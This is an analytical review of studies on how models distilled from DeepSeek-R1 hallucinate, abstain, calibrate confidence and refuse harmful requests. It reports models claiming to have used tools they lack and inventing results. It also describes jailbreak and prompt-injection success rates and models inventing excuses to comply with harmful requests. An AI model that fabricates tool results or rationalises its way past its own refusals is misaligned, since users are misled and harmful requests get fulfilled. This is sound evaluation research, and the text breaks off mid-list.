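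Larger parameter changes during training do not explain why some models hallucinate more. GLM-Z1's parameters had moved nearly 300 times as far from its base model's as DeepMath-Zero's had from its own, yet GLM-Z1 hallucinated less.

### The contrary result

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that hallucination increased after both RL and distillation, in R1 as well as in the models distilled from it. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*.

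The evaluation used three tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and HalluQA is a Chinese test of hallucination. In both, another language model judges whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to choose the correct answer to a question from two candidates. Higher scores in the table mean fewer hallucinations.

| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval-QA (%) | HalluQA (%) |
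|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |

The HaluEval-QA column doesn't make sense as a measure of hallucination alone. Random guessing would score 50%, but the 7B student scored 11.6%. Many of its responses probably had no answer in the required format and counted as errors, since it could otherwise score that low only if it could often tell right answers from wrong ones and still picked the wrong ones. If the student guessed at random whenever it gave a usable answer, fewer than a quarter of its responses were usable.

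The same problem may have lowered the students' scores on the other tests. The evidence on R1 is stronger, because R1 scored about 8 points lower than V3 on both TruthfulQA and HalluQA. But TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal answer as truthful, so a model can lose points by attempting more questions, without having lost any knowledge.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most errors came from a faulty reasoning step. In the next most common case, R1 reasoned correctly but gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning. Because the sample left out questions R1 got right, it can't show how often reasoning fixed V3's mistakes.

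Li and Ng blame RL's usual reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, most attempts give no training signal when $p$ is small. In their simplified analysis, the size of the noise in the training update, relative to its average, is

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in 100 attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal, so it can stay confidently wrong. "I don't know" also gets no reward, so this reward favors guessing, as did one of the rewards Kang and colleagues tested.

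The theory better explains why RL may fail to remove false answers than why it would add them, and it doesn't cover students that had no RL. Li and Ng's own experiment suggests that RL need not increase hallucination. They added a reward for reasoning steps that agreed with supplied passages and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on a mix of factual and mathematical questions. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its MATH-500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%.

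### Wrong answers and abstentions

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) provide the figures needed to compare these results. They used SimpleQA and FreshQA to test ordinary assistants, R1 students and models that other developers had built by applying RL to those students. FreshQA contains factual questions, including some whose answers change over time or whose premises are false.

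The table combines their accuracy figures and abstention counts. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and FreshQA has 600. The percentages are estimates because the researchers left out a small number of responses, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Ordinary assistant | 10 | 67 | 23 |
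| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 9 | 89 | 2 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distillation, then RL | 9 | 89 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary assistant | 9 | 40 | 51 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 11 | 88 | 2 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Distillation, then RL | 10 | 88 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary assistant | 25 | 65 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL | 33 | 66 | 2 |

The 32B student is slightly more accurate than the ordinary assistant, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers because it attempts nearly every question. It attempted almost all of the questions the ordinary assistant had declined and got only 3.7% of them right, so abstaining on them was reasonable. RL after distillation didn't restore abstention.

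R1 also answers nearly everything, but it benefits more from doing so. It correctly answered 11.4% of the questions that it attempted and V3 did not. Overall, its accuracy was about 7 points higher than V3's, while its share of wrong answers was almost the same. Much of the disagreement about R1 arises because it can look better than V3 on SimpleQA accuracy, which counts the additional correct answers, but worse on a test that treats caution as truthful and so credits V3 for abstaining.

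In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey co-written with Yao, Hu, Gu and colleagues still describe the effect of the full SFT and RL sequence on hallucination as debated. Zeng and colleagues' figures suggest that the sequence increases the number of correct answers in a very large model without reducing the number of wrong ones.

The Instruct models used as the baseline in the table are not the models the students started from. Training as assistants probably taught the Instruct models to abstain on some questions. The students may never have learned to abstain, rather than having learned it and then lost it. DeepSeek's filtering for correct answers probably didn't help them learn it, since "I don't know" is rarely the correct answer to a math problem.

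### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a better baseline. It compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the finished assistants their developers had started from. The benchmark covers 20 datasets with questions that have no definite answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

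The reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often on average than their starting models. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where their training should have helped most. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences are unreliable, but a drop this large is probably real.

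RL can have a similar effect without a teacher. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly released family of models, and found that RL on checkable answers made the models abstain less often. Letting reasoning models reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them worse at abstaining.

The models may still be able to recognize a bad question even when they answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often don't abstain when it isn't. In an example from *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a problem about a 36-minute payphone call gives a price for the later minutes but none for the first 16. Reasoning models routinely identify the missing price within a few sentences, then answer anyway.

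The same paper used distillation to correct this, with the model as its own teacher. Training on a single unlabeled example reduced cases in which the model overrode its own observation nearly tenfold. Its ability to detect missing information and its refusals of unsafe requests did not change. This suggests that, at least for questions with missing information, the main fault is a strong habit of finishing with an answer. The training would not help a student that recalls a fact incorrectly and doesn't detect the error.

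### Calibration after distillation

A false answer does less harm if the model gives an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

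Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer and 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.30.

Zeng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that distillation improved calibration on difficult reasoning problems. On competition mathematics, the 32B student had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.240, compared with 0.752 for the ordinary assistant. On SimpleQA, the student was worse, at 0.702 against 0.623. Some of that gap arose because the assistant had skipped many hard questions, but the student was still slightly worse on the questions both models attempted in the two factual tests, at 0.640 against 0.591. R1 scored 0.324 on SimpleQA, better than V3's 0.515, so the student ended up further from its teacher than the ordinary assistant was.

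Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, seem to contradict this. They compared the same 32B student and assistant on TriviaQA and measured an ECE of 0.042 for the student and 0.129 for the assistant. They also found better calibration in reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of their six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results throughout, which suggests a copying error. The R1 student's results are unaffected.)

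The difference in difficulty between the tests can explain most of the contradiction. The student got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right, so its average confidence must have been fairly close to 73%. On SimpleQA it got about 7% right. If nearly all its calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence there was still around 77%. A model that reported 75% confidence in every answer would look well calibrated on TriviaQA and very poorly calibrated on SimpleQA.

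The student can partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but distillation barely improved this ability. On TriviaQA, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time for the student and 77% for the assistant. On SimpleQA, the figure was about 61% for both. The student's main advantage on TriviaQA was probably its less extreme confidence, since the assistant stated 85% or 95% confidence for over 80% of its answers. Yoon and colleagues had to force the R1 student to reason about its confidence, which it rarely did unprompted, so their result may not carry over to ordinary use.

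*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that calibration depended on difficulty. Reasoning models were well calibrated on two older benchmarks where they scored highly, but poorly calibrated on harder ones, including SimpleQA.

Yao and colleagues instead measured confidence by asking each question ten times and counting how often the model gave its most common answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 on TriviaQA, only 0.015 worse than its non-reasoning version. Compared with their own non-reasoning versions, Qwen3-14B was 0.073 worse, DeepMath-Zero was 0.042 worse, and GLM-Z1-32B was 0.026 better.

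They also reported that the distilled and RL-only models had lost the internal signals that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They tested this by training a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal activity before it answered. But most of the probe accuracies in their table are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, including 63.2% and 47.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. These are different quantities and should not match to the decimal. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, so the result can't be used as evidence unless it is corrected.

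### Invented tools

Models that act as agents can also hallucinate by claiming to have used tools they don't have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools. In one task the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. The correct response in both was to say that it didn't have the right tool. When asked for a restaurant's address, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the missing tool and gave the result as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

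| Model | Hallucinated with no tool (%) | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.3 | 100 |

Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation passes on a tendency to hallucinate. That is doubtful, because with no tool available the 7B student hallucinated about four times as often as its teacher, R1. The students were again not trained from the Instruct models, and their inexperience with tools could explain much of the difference.

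Their other experiments are better evidence that reasoning contributes to hallucination. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, which doesn't change its parameters, raised its hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant tool. When it had no tool, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four responses out of 296. RL on grade-school math problems also increased invented tool use in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the training involved no tools.

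The researchers then trained that model to use tools, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. When no tool was available, the model trained to use tools directly hallucinated 41.4% of the time, up from 34.8% before training, while the one trained to reason first hallucinated 90.2% of the time. But the model that reasoned had also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the difference in hallucination rates may partly reflect how thoroughly each model had learned to rely on tools.

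Instructing the model not to use missing tools barely helped, reducing the rate to 87.5%. Training on pairs of honest and invented responses cut it to 55.8%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool use fell from 0.45 to 0.34. It fell even though the researchers had included pairs in which the right tool was available, to avoid making the model too cautious.

### Whether the errors are the teacher's

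The error rates limit how much a student could have copied. In Zeng and colleagues' two tests, the 32B student answered about 88% of the questions wrong, and R1 about 66%. Even if the student got every question wrong that R1 did, about a quarter of its wrong answers would be on questions that R1 had answered correctly or declined. When no tool was available, at least three quarters of the 7B student's hallucinations were on requests that R1 handled properly.

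The remaining errors aren't necessarily copied from the teacher either, since both models may fail on the same hard questions. A direct test would check, question by question, whether the student gives the same false answer as its teacher. It would also need a second student with a different teacher, to rule out misconceptions the models already shared before distillation. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

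Zhan and colleagues come closest to attributing false answers to the teacher. They examined questions that students had solved before distillation but failed afterward, and found fluent but false answers among the failures. They argue that RL had made the teacher overconfident and that distillation passed this on to the students. But these failures show that the students got worse, not that the teacher was overconfident on the same questions. They also found that students sometimes reached the right answer, then started an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong answer.

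A student could still inherit its teacher's willingness to answer without inheriting particular errors. R1 and its 14B and 32B students all declined about 2% of the factual questions, as one would expect if the students had copied R1's readiness to answer but not its knowledge. The 2023 warning that imitation teaches guessing was based on this mechanism. But RL alone also reduced abstention, which shows that a model can become more willing to answer without a teacher, and there is no comparison group of students distilled from a more cautious teacher than R1.

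*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each sentence in a distilled student's reasoning is under the teacher and under the student before distillation. If the probability is much higher under the teacher, the paper attributes the sentence mainly to the teacher. Researchers could apply this method to false statements, although a high probability under the teacher would not prove that the student had copied the statement from its training data.

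*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared a reasoning teacher with a non-reasoning teacher of the same size on a task of summarizing and labeling articles. A 600-million-parameter student wrote better summaries after learning from the reasoning teacher, but the same method with the non-reasoning teacher did not improve the student's summaries. The reasoning teacher's student became more specific and better at finding an article's main point, but not more faithful to the text, and it sometimes made things up when the article was short. Short articles contain few details, so a student that has learned to be specific may have to invent them.

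## Refusals in the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

R1's students attempt nearly every factual question, even when they can't answer it. Within weeks of their release, researchers began testing whether they comply just as readily with harmful requests. Imitating a stronger model doesn't always make a student less safe, since the students that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 became less toxic. But it is hard to tell whether distillation weakened refusals in the R1 students, because only the 70-billion-parameter one started from a model trained to refuse requests. The others may not have refused many harmful requests to begin with.

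### Chinese-language tests

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (March 2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested all six students on CHiSafetyBench. One part of the benchmark has multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, such as discrimination. The other part consists of risky questions and measures how often a model refuses, how often it responds responsibly with some positive guidance, and how often it gives a harmful answer. The table shows averages over the six models.

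| Models | Risky content identified (%) | Refusal rate (%) | Responsible responses (%) | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | 76.17 | 60.65 | 55.58 | 5.58 |
| R1 students | 74.00 | 59.36 | 50.65 | 3.13 |
| R1 students after safety training | 83.12 | 66.92 | 65.88 | 1.55 |

The students scored 2.17 points lower than the Instruct models at identifying risky content, 1.29 points lower on refusals and 4.93 points lower on responsible responses. Although they refused slightly less often, they also gave fewer harmful answers, with a harm rate 2.45 points lower. The paper lists this drop alongside the losses, but the researchers acknowledge that it is an improvement.

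Results varied widely between students. The smallest student accounted for more than half of the fall in the average harm rate, with a rate of 7.13% compared with 15.77% for the corresponding Instruct model. The 14B and 32B Qwen students had harm rates of 1.30% and 0.86%, while their Instruct counterparts gave no harmful answers. The 14B student also had the largest gap in refusals, with a rate of 59.40% compared with 63.93% for its Instruct counterpart.

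The paper treats the Instruct models as the students' starting models. This is correct only for the 70B student, so that student provides the benchmark's only true comparison of a model before and after distillation. Its overall refusal rate rose from 52.48% to 55.08%, although it refused fewer questions about discrimination. Its harm rate halved from 6.91% to 3.46%, but its score for identifying risky content fell from 87.43% to 82.58%. The researchers suggest that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's examples helped a Llama model that had seen little Chinese before.

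The students refused risky questions less often than R1 did. Their refusal rates ranged from 55% to 63%, while R1 refused about 67.6% of the questions and gave harmful answers to about 0.7%. Both R1 figures are inferred from the averages the paper gives with and without R1.

To repair the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The repaired students beat the Instruct models on all four averages. Across the six students and R1, mathematics scores fell by at most 3.1 points and code scores by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The paper's text reports that the repair raised refusals by 18.39 points across all seven models, but its table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, or 8.39 points.

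### English-language tests

The students look much less safe in English. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 disguised ones from WildJailbreak. The responses were classified by Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, which had matched human labels 88% of the time in a trial.

| Model | Safe on StrongREJECT (%) | Safe on WildJailbreak (%) | Safe on StrongREJECT with an empty trace (%) |
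|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 | 95.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 | 99.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 67.2 | 99.7 |
| R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 | not tested |

Larger students were generally safer. On disguised requests they came fairly close to R1, and the 70B student was safer than R1. On plain requests R1 was much safer than all of them. The researchers list the official API's settings for R1, so they may have queried it through that API, and DeepSeek's external filter may account for part of the gap.

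These figures are not refusal rates, because Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so a response could count as unsafe even if it ended in a refusal. When they judged the two parts separately, 22.4% of StrongREJECT responses had a harmful trace and a safe answer. About 4% of answers were unsafe after a safe trace, compared with about 61% after a harmful one.

The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers made the students skip the trace. Some of the gain in safety is automatic, because an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. But the answers also became safer, since only 63.5% of ordinary responses had a safe answer. The students can refuse, but something in the trace often leads them to comply. Most of them had never been trained as assistants, so they probably learned to refuse from DeepSeek's examples or from chatbot answers in their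 pretraining data.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar ranking by size on 50 plainly harmful questions. The 7B Qwen student gave unsafe responses to 60% of them, the 8B Llama student to 46% and the 32B student to 36%. Under an automated attack that keeps rewording the request, the rates were 66%, 82% and 64%. The Llama student was safer than the 7B student on plain questions but less safe under attack, so their ranking depends on the test.

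The most useful results on inheritance come from *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested the 70B student alongside R1 and the student's actual starting model. GPT-4o judged most of the responses.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (%) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B (%) | R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety policies, safe responses | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
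| Requests for help with cyberattacks, safe responses | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter, safe responses | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), attack success | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input), attack success | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Harmless requests from XSTest, full compliance | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test, but in their own results the student resisted jailbreaks better than Llama did. In the test of broad safety policies, the student was also about 11 points safer than Llama on hateful and toxic content, but more than 20 points less safe on security risks.

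Llama and R1 differ clearly on four of the tests: cyberattacks, the code interpreter, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The student moved toward R1 on all four, and on jailbreaks and prompt injection it ended up within about a point of R1's score. This looks like inheritance, particularly for jailbreaks, where the student became safer, since general damage from training would not be expected to improve safety. Another possible reason for the improvement is that writing a reasoning trace helps a model notice disguised requests, whichever teacher it learned from.

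### Decisions made in the first sentence

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the trace usually determines whether R1 and its student refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi looked for the point in the trace where this happens. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace, and had a judge model score every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.212 with only the prompt fixed to 0.108 with the trace fixed as well, so much of the variation depended on which trace the model wrote.

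The researchers then selected prompts for which the trace almost entirely determined whether the model refused. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model complete it ten times from each point. If all ten completions refused, or all ten complied, the outcome was already settled at that point. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this often happened after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the completions came to agree only gradually as the trace went on.

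One of the prompts was a request for instructions on identity theft. When the Llama student's trace began with a statement that someone was asking how to do this, all 15 completions scored 0. When it began instead with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, with no mention of anyone asking, the average score was 0.98.

The same opening sentences had similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Of the 28 openings for which the paper reports results across six prompts, 23 had average scores on the same side of 0.5 in both students. The Llama student was inconsistent on the other five. The nine openings that said the user or someone else was asking for something scored at most 0.07 in the Llama student and 0.15 in the Qwen student.

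Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited these associations from their shared teacher, which is plausible because both trained on the same examples. If traces that opened in a certain way usually ended in a refusal, a student could learn to predict the refusal from the opening without learning the reasoning in between. It would then write what looks like deliberation when the outcome is already mostly settled, much as small students learn to write that they are checking a step without checking it effectively.

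The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers did not try the openings on R1 or on a student with a different teacher. A sentence that mentions a user might lead almost any assistant to consider whether it should help. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B could also have several causes, since that model is larger, learned through reinforcement learning (RL), and was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. The researchers also chose the prompts because their outcomes varied between traces, so the finding doesn't describe how the students handle every harmful request.

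### Erosion without a weak teacher

A student could also lose refusals through fine-tuning itself, without copying its teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning an aligned model can compromise its safety even when nobody intends it. In the 2026 paper's own tests, the average safety score was 80% for Instruct models and 20% for distilled versions. Either explanation could account for this large drop.

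Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, provide better evidence for the erosion of refusals. They compared several reasoning models, including models distilled from R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts on 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time before training on subjects such as mathematics and code, and 60% to 95% after it. The exact rates depend on the low threshold for a successful attack, which was 2 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5, but the same threshold applied before and after training.

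The reasoning models often made excuses for harmful requests and then complied. Asked how to steal customers' card details, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. The models could still recognize harm when asked directly, labeling 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentences containing them until the excuses were gone. The original sentences had shifted the model's internal activity toward compliance, while the replacements had almost no effect.

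Two findings are evidence against simple copying. The model s1.1 behaved this way after training on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found no typical phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in that data. UniReason also behaved this way, and they list it among the models trained with RL alone, which have no teacher's traces to imitate.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested students whose teachers did have safety training. They fine-tuned three small Instruct models on about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. One version of each student learned from the answers alone, while the other also learned to match the token probabilities of a larger Instruct model from the same family. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench,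 another set of harmful requests.

| Student | HarmBench: before / answers alone / with teacher (%) | SORRY-Bench: before / answers alone / with teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.2 / 22.5 / 39.8 | 26.7 / 28.7 / 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 11.6 / 13.3 / 19.6 | 16.0 / 53.2 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.7 / 31.9 / 30.8 | 36.3 / 41.7 / 41.0 |

Every student became less safe in both versions, although the training data was harmless and the teachers had learned to refuse. Adding the teacher made three of the six results worse and the other three slightly better. The format of the training text sometimes mattered more than the teacher. These results come from text laid out as a chat, with the usual markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. When the Gemma student was trained with the teacher, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points with the markers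 but only 3 without them.

A model's refusals can weaken even without a separate teacher. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that safety declined when a model repeatedly trained on its own harmless outputs. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training on a safer teacher's refusals doesn't reliably prevent a decline in safety.

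### Weighing the two explanations

Fine-tuning does erode refusals, even without a permissive teacher, so some loss should be expected by default in a model that already refuses harmful requests. But erosion can't fully explain the R1 students' weak refusals. Five of the students started without refusal training, so their weak refusals mostly reflect what they failed to learn from DeepSeek's examples. Those examples were poor demonstrations of how to refuse while reasoning, because the reasoning traces came from a checkpoint that had not yet had harmlessness training. R1 itself later had that training, which could also explain why it was safer than its students on plain requests.

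Both explanations are possible only for the 70B student. Its shift toward R1 on four different tests suggests copying, but on broad policy questions it became less safe than both Llama and R1, which looks more like erosion.

Some direct evidence also suggests that students copy hesitation. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B student further on R1's safe responses and found that removing traces in which R1 wavered over a jailbreak's harmless framing from the training data cut attack success from 45% to 21%. Because the experiment added training on harmful requests, it shows that such traces can make a student easier to jailbreak, but not how much they affected the original students.

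To decide between the explanations, a researcher would have to vary only the teacher. They could train two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on answers to the same harmless questions, using a teacher that rarely refuses harmful requests for one copy and a teacher that usually refuses them for the other. A third copy, trained on the starting model's own answers, would show how much the training reduces refusals without an outside teacher. If all three lost about the same number of refusals, the training alone would be enough to explain the loss.

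None of the studies above makes this comparison for refusals. *aiXamine* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing two kinds of distilled model built from the same base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, distillation from R1 reduced resistance to attacks to almost zero, while IDA, the method used to train the Cogito models, reduced it only moderately. In Qwen2.5-14B, resistance again collapsed in the R1 version, but the Cogito version became more resistant than the base model. These results show that distillation doesn't have to destroy resistance, but they can't show that R1 caused the losses, because the training methods differed as well as the source of the answers.

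Tang and Yen varied only the teacher. They used 16,364 science and reasoning questions, and their training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They measured whether students came to accept harm, which is related to refusing but not the same. The most direct way to settle the question would be to repeat their experiment with teachers that refuse at different rates.

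## Students trained on a teacher's refusals

DeepSeek distilled R1 to pass on its reasoning, so its students' weak refusals were a side effect. Other researchers have tried to pass on safety deliberately. They give harmful requests to a model that refuses well, then train a student on its responses. In some experiments, the students became more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though the training data demonstrated the behavior they were supposed to learn.

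### Refusals from o1-mini

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* used o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as the teacher. The researchers gave it 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three assistant models on its answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's own parameters and trains a small added set called an adapter, here about 0.5% of the total parameters. They tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from another dataset, and GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or off-topic).

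The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table gives the students' unsafe response rates and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each cell shows results before training, after training on all of o1-mini's answers, and after training on only its simple refusals.

| Student | Unsafe responses: before / all / simple (%) | GSM8K: before / all / simple (%) |
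|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 / 13.9 / 5.9 | 70.4 / 62.6 / 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 / 21.6 / 12.0 | 60.6 / 53.0 / 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 / 8.3 / 4.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 / 87.7 |

Training on all the answers raised the rate of unsafe responses in all three students, by as much as 16.6 percentage points. The small rise for Llama is probably noise, since four training runs averaged about 12.4%, just below its starting rate. (The paper gives the average as 12.73%, which doesn't match the four results it lists.) The rises for Gemma and Qwen persisted over five runs each. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of an adapter gave a rate of 19.8%. Larger students also gave more unsafe responses after training. Llama-2-13B-chat, for example, went from 3.2% to 11.6%.

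Part of Qwen's rise in unsafe responses may reflect better language skills, since a model can't comply with a request it doesn't understand. In Swahili and Javanese, which were missing from the training data, its invalid responses became rarer and its unsafe ones more common.

The researchers suspected that o1-mini's more nuanced answers were making the student models less safe. They had another model sort the answers, and it labeled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" refusals, which are technically safe but discuss the sensitive topic in some depth. The other 9.7% fit neither category. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama's rate of unsafe responses was 6.67 points below its starting level and Qwen's was 1.71 points below, but Gemma's was still 6.98 points above. Mathematics scores fell by 4 to 9 points with either dataset, so that decline seems to have a separate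 cause.

Besides the boundary refusals, the smaller dataset left out the answers that fitted neither description, some of which may have complied with harmful requests. It had 43% fewer examples, so a random subset of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, and a student trained only on flat refusals could do well on this safety test by declining almost everything.

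The experiment also does not show how much of the harm came from o1-mini. Budathoki and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise after distillation on harmless tasks, so some of the harm could have come from the fine-tuning itself. Training a copy of each student on its own refusals would have helped separate the two causes.

### Why hedged refusals might teach compliance

SFT raises the probability of every token in an example, whether or not that token makes the answer safer. Suppose a simple refusal takes 20 tokens and a boundary refusal takes 300, of which 270 discuss the topic and 30 give warnings. Nearly all of the simple refusal's tokens train the student to decline, while 90% of the boundary refusal's tokens train it to write about a dangerous subject. If all of o1-mini's answers had these lengths, boundary refusals would supply about 90% of the tokens in the two groups, even though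 there are fewer of them.

The student also isn't shown how the teacher decided what to leave out, because the training data contained o1-mini's answers but not the reasoning behind them. Leo Gao described this problem for any model that imitates a better-informed expert. The teacher can discuss a topic and leave out the dangerous details because it recognizes them. The student learns to begin the discussion, then has to continue from its own knowledge and judgment. A flat refusal requires much less judgment after the first few words.

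The smallest of the three students, Gemma, got much worse, which fits this explanation. But a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also rose from 4.8% to 11.6%, while Qwen3-14B rose by less than a percentage point, so size can't account for all of the difference. The researchers also suggest that distillation amplified o1-mini's own occasional failures, but they could not test this with only one teacher.

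### Risky reasoning behind safe answers

If the missing reasoning is the problem, training on the teacher's reasoning traces as well as its answers should help. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried this with R1, whose traces are visible. They had R1 answer disguised harmful questions, used a safety classifier to remove unsafe responses, and kept 1,000 of the rest. They added 100 harmless questions with R1's answers to limit over-refusal. They then trained Qwen3-14B and R1's 7B, 8B and 32B students on this data.

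The students remained unsafe. Averaged over plain questions and two kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 59% to 41%, and for Qwen3-14B it fell only from 60% to 58%. When the researchers read R1's traces, they found five risky patterns:

- The trace never recognizes that the request is harmful.
- It recognizes the harm but still weighs whether to fulfill the harmful request itself ("strong vacillation").
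- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking framing around it, such as a role the user has asked the model to play ("weak vacillation").
- It adds details that would help someone cause harm.
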